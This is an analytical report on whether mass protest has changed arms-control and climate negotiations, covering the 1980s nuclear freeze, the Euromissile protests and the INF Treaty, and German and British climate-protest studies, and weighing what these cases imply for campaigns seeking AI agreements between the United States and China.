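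The 99 senators' vote to protect state AI laws is much weaker evidence of support for a treaty. The coalition agreed on the rights of states, the safety of children and a dislike of large technology companies, but not on restraining American AI in cooperation with China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, who was on the winning side, told AP that "everyone in the conservative movement agrees we need to beat China". Some of the 99 senators would be among the first to oppose a treaty, and 34 votes could block one. The victory also did not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the government to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened those states' broadband money, which was much of what the Senate had refused to do.

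### What would show a causal effect

Expert statements and protests certainly got media coverage, which is their best-documented effect. To show that they changed public opinion, researchers would need to ask the same poll question at short intervals before and after a statement that came out when there was no other AI news. Such periods have become rare. In September 2026, Coxon's warning, the hacking stories and a protest in Downing Street all fell within about two weeks, so no poll could separate their effects.

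Internal records are the best evidence of what influenced national policy. If the extinction statement caused the Bletchley summit, Downing Street's files should show no plan for a summit before 30 May 2023 and one soon afterwards, with the statement as a reason. A plan dating from 24 May would instead point to the company leaders Sunak met that day. Historians of the test ban can cite what Dulles told Eisenhower because those records are open. The equivalent records for Sunak are not yet open, so a campaign that claims credit for the summit is guessing. The Senate vote is easier to study because each senator's office logs its calls. Comparing those logs with the time each senator changed sides could show whether the senators who received the most calls changed first.

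Claims that campaigns brought about an international agreement need the strictest test, because two governments have to move. One good sign would be a clause that matched a campaign's published wording and that neither government had proposed. The military agreement between Trump and Xi does not meet this test. Marchers in about twenty cities demanded a treaty on 14 November, six days before Bessent announced the agreement, but they had asked for a ban on superintelligence, which Trump rejected outright in Shenzhen. The agreement instead extended a commitment that the previous president had made before any of the marches.

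*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by the economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues, used rainfall to measure the effect of the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places and not in others, which is close to a random experiment. Where it stayed dry and the rallies were larger, Republicans won more votes in 2010 and members of Congress voted more conservatively. The same method could apply to the October walkout over AI, because it took place in 50 cities and campuses on one day. With two dozen people at each site, the method would detect no effect, because no survey can detect the difference between 24 protesters and 12. It might detect one if crowds reached the thousands and organisers counted heads the same way everywhere, which they did not do in London or San Francisco this year.

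## Whether mass protest changed superpower arms control: the nuclear freeze

In June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York to ask the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. That was thousands of times more than any march on AI has drawn. Many of President Ronald Reagan's White House papers are now open, so historians can compare the protesters' claims with what officials wrote at the time, but they still disagree about how much the protests changed.

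### From a short proposal to a mass movement

By late 1979 several peace groups wanted the United States to halt nuclear weapons production on its own. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher who wanted to unite the scattered peace groups, told them that December that the great majority of Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to halt together. Her institute and three peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. It proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg argued that the arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping, and that each could check the other's compliance by means it already had.

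Forsberg planned to win over peace organisations first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then middle-class voters, and to enter electoral politics only at the end. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, less patient supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Reagan won the presidency the same day. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 western Massachusetts communities that voted for him.

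Much of the movement's growth then came in reaction to Reagan, who began a very large military build-up and said in October 1981 that a limited nuclear war was possible, apparently meaning one confined to Europe. By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had backed the freeze. The New York rally on 12 June was the largest political demonstration the country had seen. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, gives the campaign's own count of the national vote as 11.6 million to 7.9 million. In polls the next year, support averaged 72 per cent.

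Congress was more cautious. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a nonbinding resolution that asked the American and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 that August. Democrats gained seats in November, and in May 1983 the House passed a new version by 278 to 149. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, set it aside that autumn by 58 to 40. Soon after the House vote, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads that a freeze would have stopped. Maar concludes that many members' support for the freeze was mostly rhetorical.

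The movement faded quickly after that. News coverage fell off after 1983. In September of that year a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made Americans less willing to trust Moscow with an agreement. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 of the 50 states. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, which had campaigned for the 1963 test ban.

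### The missiles in Europe

European protesters had a more immediate target, the 572 American medium-range missiles that the NATO allies agreed in December 1979 to station in Western Europe from late 1983. The missiles, which newspapers called Euromissiles, were Pershing IIs and ground-launched cruise missiles. NATO was responding to the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union was already deploying, and the allies also agreed to offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons.

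About 200,000 people protested in Bonn during Reagan's visit in June 1982. In October 1983 organisers counted about 550,000 protesters in The Hague, equal to about one in every 26 people in the Netherlands. Women had been camping outside the Greenham Common airbase in England since 1981.

The protests did not stop the missile deployments. West German voters re-elected Helmut Kohl, a chancellor who supported deployment, in March 1983. His majority approved it on 22 November, the week after the first cruise missiles reached Greenham, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles on 23 November. Only the Dutch government hesitated for long, putting off its decision until 1985 because it doubted that its parliament would agree.

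### How the White House fought back

Until the end of 1981 the administration worried more about European protesters than American ones. That changed within weeks of the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. The White House set up an interagency body, the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, to win back public opinion.

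Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, later described the effort to Wittner for an article in Boston Review. McFarlane chaired a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies. He told them that they and all their deputies each had to make at least four public appearances within thirty days, spread over the country's fourteen main media markets. At every stop they were to find four kinds of audience, including a college and a drive-time radio show. The effort lasted about a year.

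White House advisers disagreed about how to respond to the freeze movement. Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, warned in April 1982 that they could at best "minimize the intensity" of it, and advised against mocking people whose beliefs might have strong moral roots. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, wanted the president to borrow the word "freeze" for his own policy. Others hoped to divide the coalition. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (Peterson, 2011) quotes a December 1982 memo that proposed using the issue of abortion to take the initiative away from the Catholic bishops, who were drafting a letter against the arms race. Cavaney also assumed that nearly all evangelical Christians would take the president's side, but a 1983 poll found that they favoured the freeze by about three to one.

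At a press conference in November 1982, Reagan said there was "no question about foreign agents" having helped to instigate the freeze movement's big demonstrations, though he thought most supporters were sincere. His main source was an article in *Reader's Digest*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed Forsberg's reply. The Digest article traced the campaign to a February 1981 speech by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, ten months after she published the Call. Two Soviet guests did speak at the campaign's first conference, but they were unenthusiastic about a freeze and urged Americans to ratify the SALT II arms treaty instead. In March 1983 the government released an FBI report which found that Moscow did not control or manipulate the movement. Peterson thinks the charge persuaded few people but left some doubt, partly because the campaign had no single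 leader to answer it.

The president's most effective reply was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield that would destroy missiles in flight. He announced it on 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its debate on the new freeze resolution, and said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He now claimed to share the antinuclear groups' goal and to have a way of reaching it without trusting Moscow. The groups also found it hard to organise protests against a research project, since there was nothing yet to photograph or blockade. Gallup last asked Americans about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters later asked about SDI.

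Some of SDI's advocates saw its political use in advance. The physicist Edward Teller recommended the technology to Reagan in July 1982 as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. His letter doesn't prove that Reagan adopted the idea for that reason. Reagan also faced a vote on the MX in May, and he disliked a policy that left Americans without any defence against missiles.

### Whether protest brought the administration to the table

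Reagan wanted to finish his build-up before he negotiated. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, revisiting his early research comparing the freeze with the protests against nuclear testing, concluded in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that the freeze campaign made the administration negotiate with the Soviets earlier than it had intended.

Different movements helped to start the two sets of talks. The talks on medium-range missiles opened in Geneva in November 1981, when the freeze was still a minor American campaign. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, traces them to pressure from Western Europe. Reagan's first national security adviser, Richard Allen, rejected that pressure as "blackmail", but the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted talks to keep the allies' support. Haig prevailed in May 1981, after the West German chancellor,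 Helmut Schmidt, told Reagan that the talks were politically essential. Schmidt was under pressure from protesters, but NATO had promised negotiations in 1979, before the large marches, so some talks would probably have taken place without the protests.

The case that protest changed arms control is stronger for the talks on long-range weapons. Reagan presented his proposal on 9 May 1982, in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois, two months after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. Santese found in the interagency group's records that it had advised Reagan to show quickly that he shared the public's fear, and that the speech followed this advice. He therefore had to make an offer before the build-up was complete. Miller had already written in *Nuclear Arms Control*, while the debate was growing, that the White House could be "dragged into strategic arms control talks" much sooner than it preferred.

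The Reagan administration had already said in autumn 1981 that strategic arms talks would take place, so the protesters affected only when they began, and nobody has shown by how much. The earlier start did not lead to an early agreement. The Soviets abandoned both the strategic and the intermediate-range missile talks at the end of 1983, and Reagan signed no arms control treaty in his first term.

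### Whether protest shaped the proposals

On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the Euromissiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its own medium-range missiles, a proposal that became known as the zero option. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a European antinuclear campaigner. He told her with a chuckle that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

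Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who opposed most arms control, designed the proposal and did not expect it to succeed. It asked Moscow to give up missiles it had already built in return for a promise that the United States would not deploy its own. Thomas Graham of the US arms control agency later called the offer "a formula for stalemate", intended to let the American deployments go ahead. Perle's boss, Caspar Weinberger, hesitated only because he feared that the Soviets might accept. Yet Reagan, McFarlane and the presidential counsellor Edwin Meese all later linked the proposal to the European demonstrations. It seems that the protests made an attractive offer necessary, and that opponents of arms control then chose one they expected Moscow to refuse.

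Protest also helped soften the American offer. In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, worked out an informal compromise with his Soviet counterpart on a walk in the woods near Geneva, but it was not adopted. That December George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, warned Reagan that allied governments could not withstand the pressure against the missiles unless Washington looked reasonable. In March 1983 Reagan proposed that each side keep 300 warheads for the time being, with zero as the eventual goal. For *Beyond two-level games*, Knopf (1993) interviewed 23 American officials about arms control, and 17 of them brought up the medium-range talks or European pressure without being asked.

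That finding complicates Putnam's two-level game, in which negotiators need their own country's consent. Protesters in Bonn had no say over what the US Senate would ratify, but they could frighten a West German government whose cooperation Washington needed. Knopf therefore adds allies as a third level. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) also objects that much research treats domestic politics only as a reason agreements fail, and so overlooks how protest might lead governments to want them.

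The protesters had much less influence over the details. The administration's first offer on long-range weapons would have cut land-based missiles, in which the Soviets were ahead, and contained no freeze. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that after the public backlash, officials reworked the idea of "strategic stability", a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, to make their existing policies look legitimate. Knopf concludes that, in general, protest movements have little influence over what goes into a treaty once serious bargaining begins.

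### Whether protest restrained the rhetoric

Of the four effects, the change in what Reagan said about nuclear war is the easiest to date. In October 1981 he had mused about a limited nuclear exchange. On 17 April 1982 he told the country that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that he was with those who protested against it. This was five weeks after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, a day after Cavaney's memo, and on the eve of a week of antinuclear events in 650 communities. In memos that month, Clark explained why the White House wanted a new tone: it had to persuade worried Americans that its policies would make a nuclear holocaust less likely.

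Conservatives noticed at once. In July Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative fundraising committee, complained to the White House that the peace movement had co-opted the administration rather than the reverse. He exaggerated, since Reagan still opposed the freeze and in March 1983 called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Reagan softened his language about nuclear war well before his language about the Soviets.

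Reagan became more conciliatory in a speech on 16 January 1984, which stressed the American and Soviet common interest in avoiding war. Wittner's article in Boston Review attributes the speech largely to the protests, and an election was ten months away. But Jack Matlock, who wrote most of the speech, said he meant Soviet leaders to take it seriously. In November 1985, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, included Reagan's earlier line that a nuclear war cannot be won in a joint statement at Geneva. The line had helped to calm American voters, and it was now a shared commitment of the two governments, although it limited no weapons.

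### Whether protest made the 1987 treaty possible

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished the missiles that Europeans had marched against. It required the Soviet Union to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

Wittner argues that protest led Washington to propose the zero option for intermediate-range missiles in 1981. In his account, Gorbachev later listened to antinuclear campaigners, and to scientists who met their Soviet counterparts, and gave up his insistence that any missile deal also limit SDI. He argues that this left the Reagan administration unable to back out of its own offer. Shultz wrote that a reversal would have been "political dynamite".

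The evidence for the second step is unusually good. According to notes taken by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev told a private Politburo meeting in February 1987 that separating the missiles from SDI would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". He had no foreign audience to flatter there. He also told *The Washington Post* in 1988 that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements, but this is weaker evidence because he was courting Western opinion and had good reason to say so.

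But the 1987 INF Treaty also depended on the missile deployment that protesters had tried to prevent. The Soviet Union gave up its intermediate-range missiles in exchange for the removal of American ones already in Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. If the marches had stopped deployment in 1983, Moscow would have had much less reason to make that trade. The zero option came partly from the protesters' banners, but it had bargaining value because governments deployed the missiles despite the protests.

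The timing also suggests that protest was not the main cause. The talks collapsed in late 1983, during mass protests. By the time Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in 1987, the American movement had shrunk so much that it was merging with another group. The biggest change between those dates was in the Soviet leadership, which Gorbachev took over in 1985.

### Explanations that need fewer protesters

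Gorbachev's leadership is the strongest rival explanation for the treaty. He took power in March 1985 and within three years had accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. But his leadership can't explain the change in Reagan's rhetoric or the opening of both sets of talks, which came before 1985.

Reagan's fear of nuclear war is harder to separate from the effect of the protests. In 1945 he had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and in 1986 he welcomed Gorbachev's plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons, over the objections of his officials. His belief, held since 1945, probably explains why he went further than his advisers wanted, but it cannot explain why he began to voice it so often in April 1982. Knopf suggests that the freeze helped to bring out a hostility to nuclear weapons that Reagan already had.

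The Soviets shot down the airliner in September 1983, and in November some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets seemed truly afraid of being attacked. This war scare may have affected his speech in January 1984, but it came too late to explain his proposals of 1981 and 1982. Matlock also recalled that when he joined the White House staff, some months before the speech, officials told him the president had decided it was time to negotiate.

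Protest and fear probably reinforced each other. Reagan gave both the danger and the politics as reasons when he told Shultz in the autumn of 1983 that if things got "hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. He had also watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that about 100 million Americans saw that November. It left him "greatly depressed", while his staff listed 26 ways to respond publicly to the film.

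Allied governments mattered most in 1981 and 1982, when they turned their citizens' protests into diplomatic pressure. By 1987 they were resisting arms control. Margaret Thatcher had supported the zero option in the hope that Moscow would never accept it, and Washington had to press the British and West German governments to go along with the treaty. A shift of influence inside the administration also helped the treaty. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter on Nitze's career, describes Shultz as Reagan's indispensable adviser, ahead of Weinberger, by the start of the president's second term.

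The remaining explanation is that the arms build-up forced the Soviets to deal. George H. W. Bush argued this in 1992, saying that the administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and that strength had worked. This explanation fits the Euromissiles fairly well but long-range weapons badly, because Congress refused much of that build-up. In December 1982 it held up money for the MX missile, which was the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon, according to Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983). Congress eventually paid for 50 of a proposed 200. Shultz later said that America's difficulty in deploying land-based missiles had been a reason to push hard for a treaty on them, so in that case weakness encouraged negotiation.

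Wittner supported the freeze and Knopf organised for it as a student, which may have influenced their accounts. Peterson admires Wittner's work but thinks it gives the movement too much credit for Reagan's second term, when its influence was mostly gone. Former officials would rather be remembered for firmness than for fear of losing an election, so their accounts may also be biased. Judging by the dates and documents, protest most clearly changed Reagan's words and the timing of the talks on long-range weapons. It also helped to produce the proposal that became the INF Treaty, but Gorbachev had more influence on the treaty itself.

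### What the movement did not get

Neither government adopted the freeze. Reagan made sure his negotiators never discussed one, and his build-up largely continued. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles but only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads.

Wittner nevertheless argues that the campaign achieved its goals, because by the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had begun to cut their arsenals. These changes did follow the campaign, but the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 would have ended its part in the arms race anyway, and nobody can say how much of the halt would have happened without the movement. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when President Donald Trump accused Russia of cheating and withdrew the United States, and there was no protest on the scale of 1982 to defend it.

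### What carries over to AI

Knopf's dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, identifies four ways citizens' movements can influence arms control. All four are harder to use in campaigns for AI agreements, and some are much harder.

| How a movement can influence policy | In the freeze years | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| It combines with public opinion to threaten politicians at elections | Republican strategists saw fear of nuclear war as Reagan's weak point into August 1984, and he then won 49 states | Most voters want regulation, but few rank an AI catastrophe high among their worries |
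| It breaks the consensus among leaders or changes the majority in Congress | Congress cut the MX programme | Congress can pass laws, but it cannot refuse money that companies raise privately |
| It supplies ideas that some officials can use in internal arguments | Haig and Shultz used European unrest to argue for talks | Campaigners can do this wherever an official already wants an agreement |
| Foreign governments appeal to it in their public diplomacy | Brezhnev announced a halt to new SS-20s in European Russia, and Gorbachev later separated the missiles from SDI | Beijing could appeal to American campaigners, but opponents would then call them its agents |

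Taxpayers paid for the MX missile, so Congress could stop it by refusing the money. A movement could block it by changing thirty votes, and the administration knew it needed a believable negotiating position to get the funding. AI companies pay for their own data centres, so to stop one, Congress would have to pass a law over the industry's opposition and probably the president's veto, which takes far more votes than refusing to spend.

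The freeze also concerned existing weapons, whereas campaigners against superintelligence want to stop something that nobody has built. Each superpower knew roughly how many missiles the other had, and satellites could count the silos, but they can't measure an AI system's abilities. Forsberg could also argue that stopping would leave the two sides level. The United States and China are not level in AI, or at least do not agree that they are, so a halt would keep one of them in second place.

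An AI movement that took as long as the freeze to get a treaty could also end up with one that covered obsolete systems. Seven years and eight months passed between Forsberg's Call and the INF Treaty. The arsenals grew and improved in that time, but a missile in 1987 was recognisably the same kind of weapon as a missile in 1980. In early 2019, the same length of time before November 2026, OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a language model that struggled to keep a page of text coherent.

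Some lessons from the freeze apply to AI despite these differences. In one poll, 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but that did not lead them to vote for the candidate who offered it, and AI campaigners with similar numbers should expect the same. The movement was accused of serving Moscow even though it asked both superpowers to stop, so demanding a treaty with China will not protect AI campaigners from the charge of serving Beijing. A government could also respond to an AI campaign as Reagan did to the freeze, by promising a technical defence, which could calm the public even if it did not work or exist.

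The zero option suggests that it is worth securing offers even when they are insincere. Reagan's advisers saw no risk in the proposal because they thought the Soviet Union would never accept it, but six years later they had to keep their word. Demis Hassabis would be in a similar position, given his reported remark in Davos, if Google DeepMind's competitors ever agreed to pause.

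## Whether mass climate protest changed international negotiations

Climate campaigners have mobilised more people than the nuclear freeze did. More than seven million joined a global strike over two Fridays in September 2019, most of them in support of Fridays for Future, the movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strike in Sweden. Many of the relevant government papers are still closed, so historians can't yet trace the protesters' influence as they have traced the freeze campaign's influence on Reagan. Researchers have instead measured it with surveys, election results and mobile phone records.

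A march in Berlin can change a deal among nearly 200 governments only if it makes more people worry about climate change, that worry affects votes, the votes change national policy, and the policy changes what the government offers or accepts in UN talks. The effect of protest on concern and votes is well measured, at least in Germany. Its effect on policy is disputed, and the last step has barely been studied. No published study appears to compare protest directly with countries' pledges or negotiating positions.

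### Protest and public concern

Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a large German survey conducted all year round. They chose 17 protests between 2016 and 2020 that had made the evening news, and compared people interviewed in the two weeks before each protest with those interviewed in the two weeks after. Whether an interview took place before or after a protest was largely a matter of chance, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Across 24,535 observations, the share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. The increase had not vanished five or six weeks later.

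The protests' effect on concern was small partly because 81 per cent of Germans were already concerned in 2015. Protests did more when concern was lower beforehand, which might encourage AI campaigners, whose issue is newer. But these protests all reached national television, and few AI marches have. Brehm and Gruhl also found that protests reduced the number of people with no concern but did not clearly increase the number who were very concerned, whom politicians have more reason to fear.

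In Germany, the share of people who named the environment among the country's most pressing problems rose from around 10 per cent to almost 60 per cent during 2019. Protest can't explain all of the increase, since Germany had just been through a severe drought. *A Window for Climate Action* (Smith et al., 2019) noted record concern in Britain but hardly any change in the United States, where students also went on strike.

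In surveys for the German Environment Agency, the share of people who called environmental and climate protection very important fell from 65 per cent in 2020 to 54 per cent later, about the same as in 2016, according to the Goethe-Institut. International negotiations take years, so a movement may need to hold public attention for much longer than Fridays for Future did.

### Protest and votes

The best study of protest and votes is *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (2024), by Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues. They listed nearly 4,000 German climate protests in 2019 and used anonymised phone data to estimate how many people from each county travelled to them. They compared these estimates with the change in the Green Party's vote share in European, state and federal elections, using 960 county results. Where participation was one standard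 deviation higher (roughly the gap between an ordinary county and a fairly active one), the Green vote share rose by an extra 0.76 percentage points.

Counties that were already becoming greener might have had both more protests and more Green votes. Fabel and colleagues addressed this by using rainfall, as economists had done with the Tea Party. Rain on 15 March 2019, the first global strike day, kept people at home and seems to have left the local movement smaller afterwards. They estimated an effect of 0.43 points, but plausible values ranged from almost zero to 0.85, and the result was not statistically significant in a more standard version of the calculation. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

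The ifo Institute's *Climate Protests Helped the Greens in Germany's 2019–2021 Elections* estimates that the whole movement contributed 0.45 percentage points of the Greens' 6.3-point gain, or about 7 per cent of it. That was worth about three of the 736 seats in the parliament elected in September 2021. The Greens did not join the federal government until that December, a month after the Glasgow climate summit.

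Fabel and colleagues found the link between protest and voting intentions only among people who lived with children under 18. Many protesters were too young to vote, but they seem to have persuaded their parents, who mostly switched from other large parties. Voters already trusted the Greens on climate, and the electoral system gives small parties seats. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) found that the protests also raised support for Green parties across Europe in the 2019 European elections. AI campaigners have no obvious equivalent of the Greens, so a voter who comes to fear superintelligence may find no party that offers much on it.

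### Protest and national policy

Protest can change what politicians say on social media without detectably changing what they say in parliament, where it matters more. *Does Protest Influence Political Speech?* (Barrie, Fleming and Rowan, 2023) matched British school strikes between 2017 and 2019 with about 2.4 million tweets and 150,000 parliamentary speeches by 553 MPs. On the day of a protest in their constituency and the day after, MPs posted on average 0.11 more climate tweets a day than they otherwise would have, but there was no detectable effect on their speeches. Barrie and colleagues chose Britain because they thought an effect was especially likely there, since all the main parties supported climate action and MPs have to win a local seat.

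Despite that result, the protests may still have affected Parliament as a whole. Climate speeches by these MPs rose from about one a day in 2017 and 2018 to 3.6 a day in 2019. But Barrie and colleagues compared MPs with one another after removing whatever affected all of them at the same time. If a huge march in London led every MP to talk more about climate, their method would not detect that shared increase. A study described by Oxford Population Health used machine learning to classify the arguments in British parliamentary debates from 2017 to 2022. It found that arguments for climate action increased when protests took place, as did arguments for delay, to a lesser extent. This approach can detect a national effect, but it can't easily separate the effect of protest from that of other news.

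The Oxford study credits protest with influencing Britain's 2019 law to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Ministers had asked their official advisers about a tougher target in October 2018, after a UN scientific report on the dangers of 1.5°C of warming and two weeks before Extinction Rebellion launched. So protest did not put net zero on the agenda, but it may well have made the law easier to pass. In May 2019 the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, cited an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism" when he asked the House of Commons to declare a climate emergency. Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail* identifies such a declaration as one of Extinction Rebellion's three demands. The motion passed but did not bind the government, and the net zero law followed in June.

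Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?*, point out that researchers disagree about how far policy follows public opinion. Using data from 1974 to 2015, Anderson and colleagues found that European countries adopted more renewable energy policies after the public became more environmentally minded. Campaigners most often cite Agnone's study of American federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1988, which found that public opinion had more effect on legislation when protest was also high. The Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which pays for climate activism, calls this an "amplification effect" and treats it as a strong argument for protest. If the effect holds, protest helps a cause most when it already has majority support, as AI regulation does. However, Agnone studied a period before the American parties divided sharply over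 climate, when politicians could back an environmental law without breaking with their party.

*Going Green*, by Muñoz, Olzak and Soule, tracked US states from 1990 to 2007 and found that carbon dioxide emissions declined where environmental protest increased, even after accounting for each state's environmental policies, petrol taxes and political attitudes. Surprisingly, this suggests that protest worked partly by some route other than the laws the study counted, perhaps by putting pressure on companies. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether protest changes what a national government will promise abroad. Michigan State University's *Environmental activism works, study shows* describes a similar-sounding study of state emissions, but that study measured environmentalism by how a state's representatives voted in Congress, so it is no evidence about protest.

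### National politics and positions in the talks

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to strengthen it every five years. Several researchers have tried to explain why some pledges are more ambitious than others.

*The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019) scored the pledges of 170 countries by how much the world would warm if every country made a comparable effort. Democracies and countries vulnerable to climate change made stronger pledges than otherwise similar countries, while countries that earned more from coal made weaker ones. Public support for climate action under the agreement made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test because opinion data covered only 38 of the countries, and people in nearly all of them were strongly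 in favour.

For *The Power of Peers* (2025), Van Coppenolle searched the literature in December 2023 for studies that compare countries' climate pledges and explain their ambition, and found seven. Between them they test income, fossil fuels, democracy, disasters, values, trust and the share of elderly people, but none tests protest. Her own analysis points to the influence of other countries. Pledges grow more alike over time among countries that are in the same region, have similar levels of democracy or take similar positions in world politics. A researcher who found strong pledges in neighbouring countries with large protests would have to rule out that the governments were copying one another before crediting the protests.

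The nearest thing to evidence on organised pressure concerns consultation. *What determines climate ambition?* examined revised pledges from 111 countries and found that countries that consulted civil society, business and labour groups were more likely to strengthen their pledges. Consultation is closer to quiet persuasion than to mass protest, although a government may invite only groups it has noticed because they protested.

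Governments' negotiating positions are harder to observe than their pledges. Bailer and Weiler (2014) built a dataset of governments' positions before the Copenhagen summit and found that a country's vulnerability, power and democratic status were among the best predictors. Genovese used statements by businesses and governments at the UN talks and found that governments were less willing to cooperate when their high-emission industries faced foreign competition. Weiler's *International Negotiations and Public Opinion* comes closest to the study campaigners need. It compares democracies' positions before Copenhagen with their citizens' views on the environment and the economy, but it doesn't measure protest.

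Fabel and colleagues' evidence from Germany does not show that protest changed international negotiations, because the European Union submits one pledge for all its members. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the national climate law was inadequate, in a case that young activists had helped to bring. Within weeks the government raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55 to 65 per cent. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling among the events that followed the protests. The EU had already set a target of 55 per cent in December 2020 and did not change it after the ruling, so Germany's movement won a stronger national target without strengthening the pledge that Germany took to Glasgow.

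### Copenhagen, Paris and Glasgow

Comparison with two other summits shows that the success of the Paris summit after huge marches, which campaigners often cite, is weak evidence that protest changed the negotiations.

| Summit | Protest | Bargaining between governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, December 2009 | Tens of thousands marched in the city during the talks | Five leaders settled the text on the last day | A nonbinding accord, which the conference merely "took note" of |
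| Paris, December 2015 | More than 300,000 marched in New York in 2014, by the organisers' count, and hundreds of thousands worldwide just before the summit | The United States and China had agreed targets a year earlier | A binding agreement in which countries set their own targets |
| Glasgow, November 2021 | More than seven million had joined the 2019 strikes, and about 100,000 marched in the city, according to organisers | India, with China's backing, softened the wording on coal at the last minute | A promise to "phase down" coal power and a request for stronger pledges |

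Copenhagen failed despite the protests before it, and Glasgow, which followed the most protest, did not achieve the most. But the summits also differed in other ways. Copenhagen took place during the financial crisis, and the US Senate had not passed the climate bill that President Barack Obama needed to back up his offer. Governments there were also trying to negotiate national targets with one another, whereas at Paris they let each country choose its own, an idea that grew partly out of Copenhagen's failure. Glasgow was not meant to produce a new treaty, since one already existed.

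The order of events is also misleading. Governments announce summit dates in advance and campaigners plan their marches around them, so a large protest will come just before almost any important summit, whatever the outcome. Paris was an exception, since the French government banned the main march after the terrorist attacks of 13 November. Protesters left thousands of empty shoes in the Place de la République instead, and negotiators reached an agreement two weeks later.

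### The 2014 deal between the United States and China

In November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2025, and China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. The two countries were the largest emitters, and each had long used the other's inaction as an excuse. Their agreement made it much easier for other countries to offer pledges the following year.

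US and Chinese officials worked in secret for about nine months on the joint climate announcement of November 2014. Secretary of State John Kerry raised the idea in Beijing early that year, and Obama wrote to Xi about it in the spring. The talks were well advanced by the time of the People's Climate March in New York on 21 September. Two days after the march, Obama told other leaders at the United Nations, "Our citizens keep marching. We cannot pretend we do not hear them." He had just met China's vice premier, Zhang Gaoli, in the same building.

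Obama's words show that he found the march useful, but not that it changed the offer. He had already published a plan to cut emissions in 2013 and proposed limits on power stations in June 2014. Fear of voters doesn't explain the deal either, since he could not run again and his opponents had won control of the Senate eight days before he announced it. Xi faced no climate marches at home. Tørstad and colleagues cite research which found that public anger about dirty air led Chinese provinces to adopt more policies against pollution between 2011 and 2015. That anger, which Western protesters did not cause, may have made a limit on coal more attractive to Xi.

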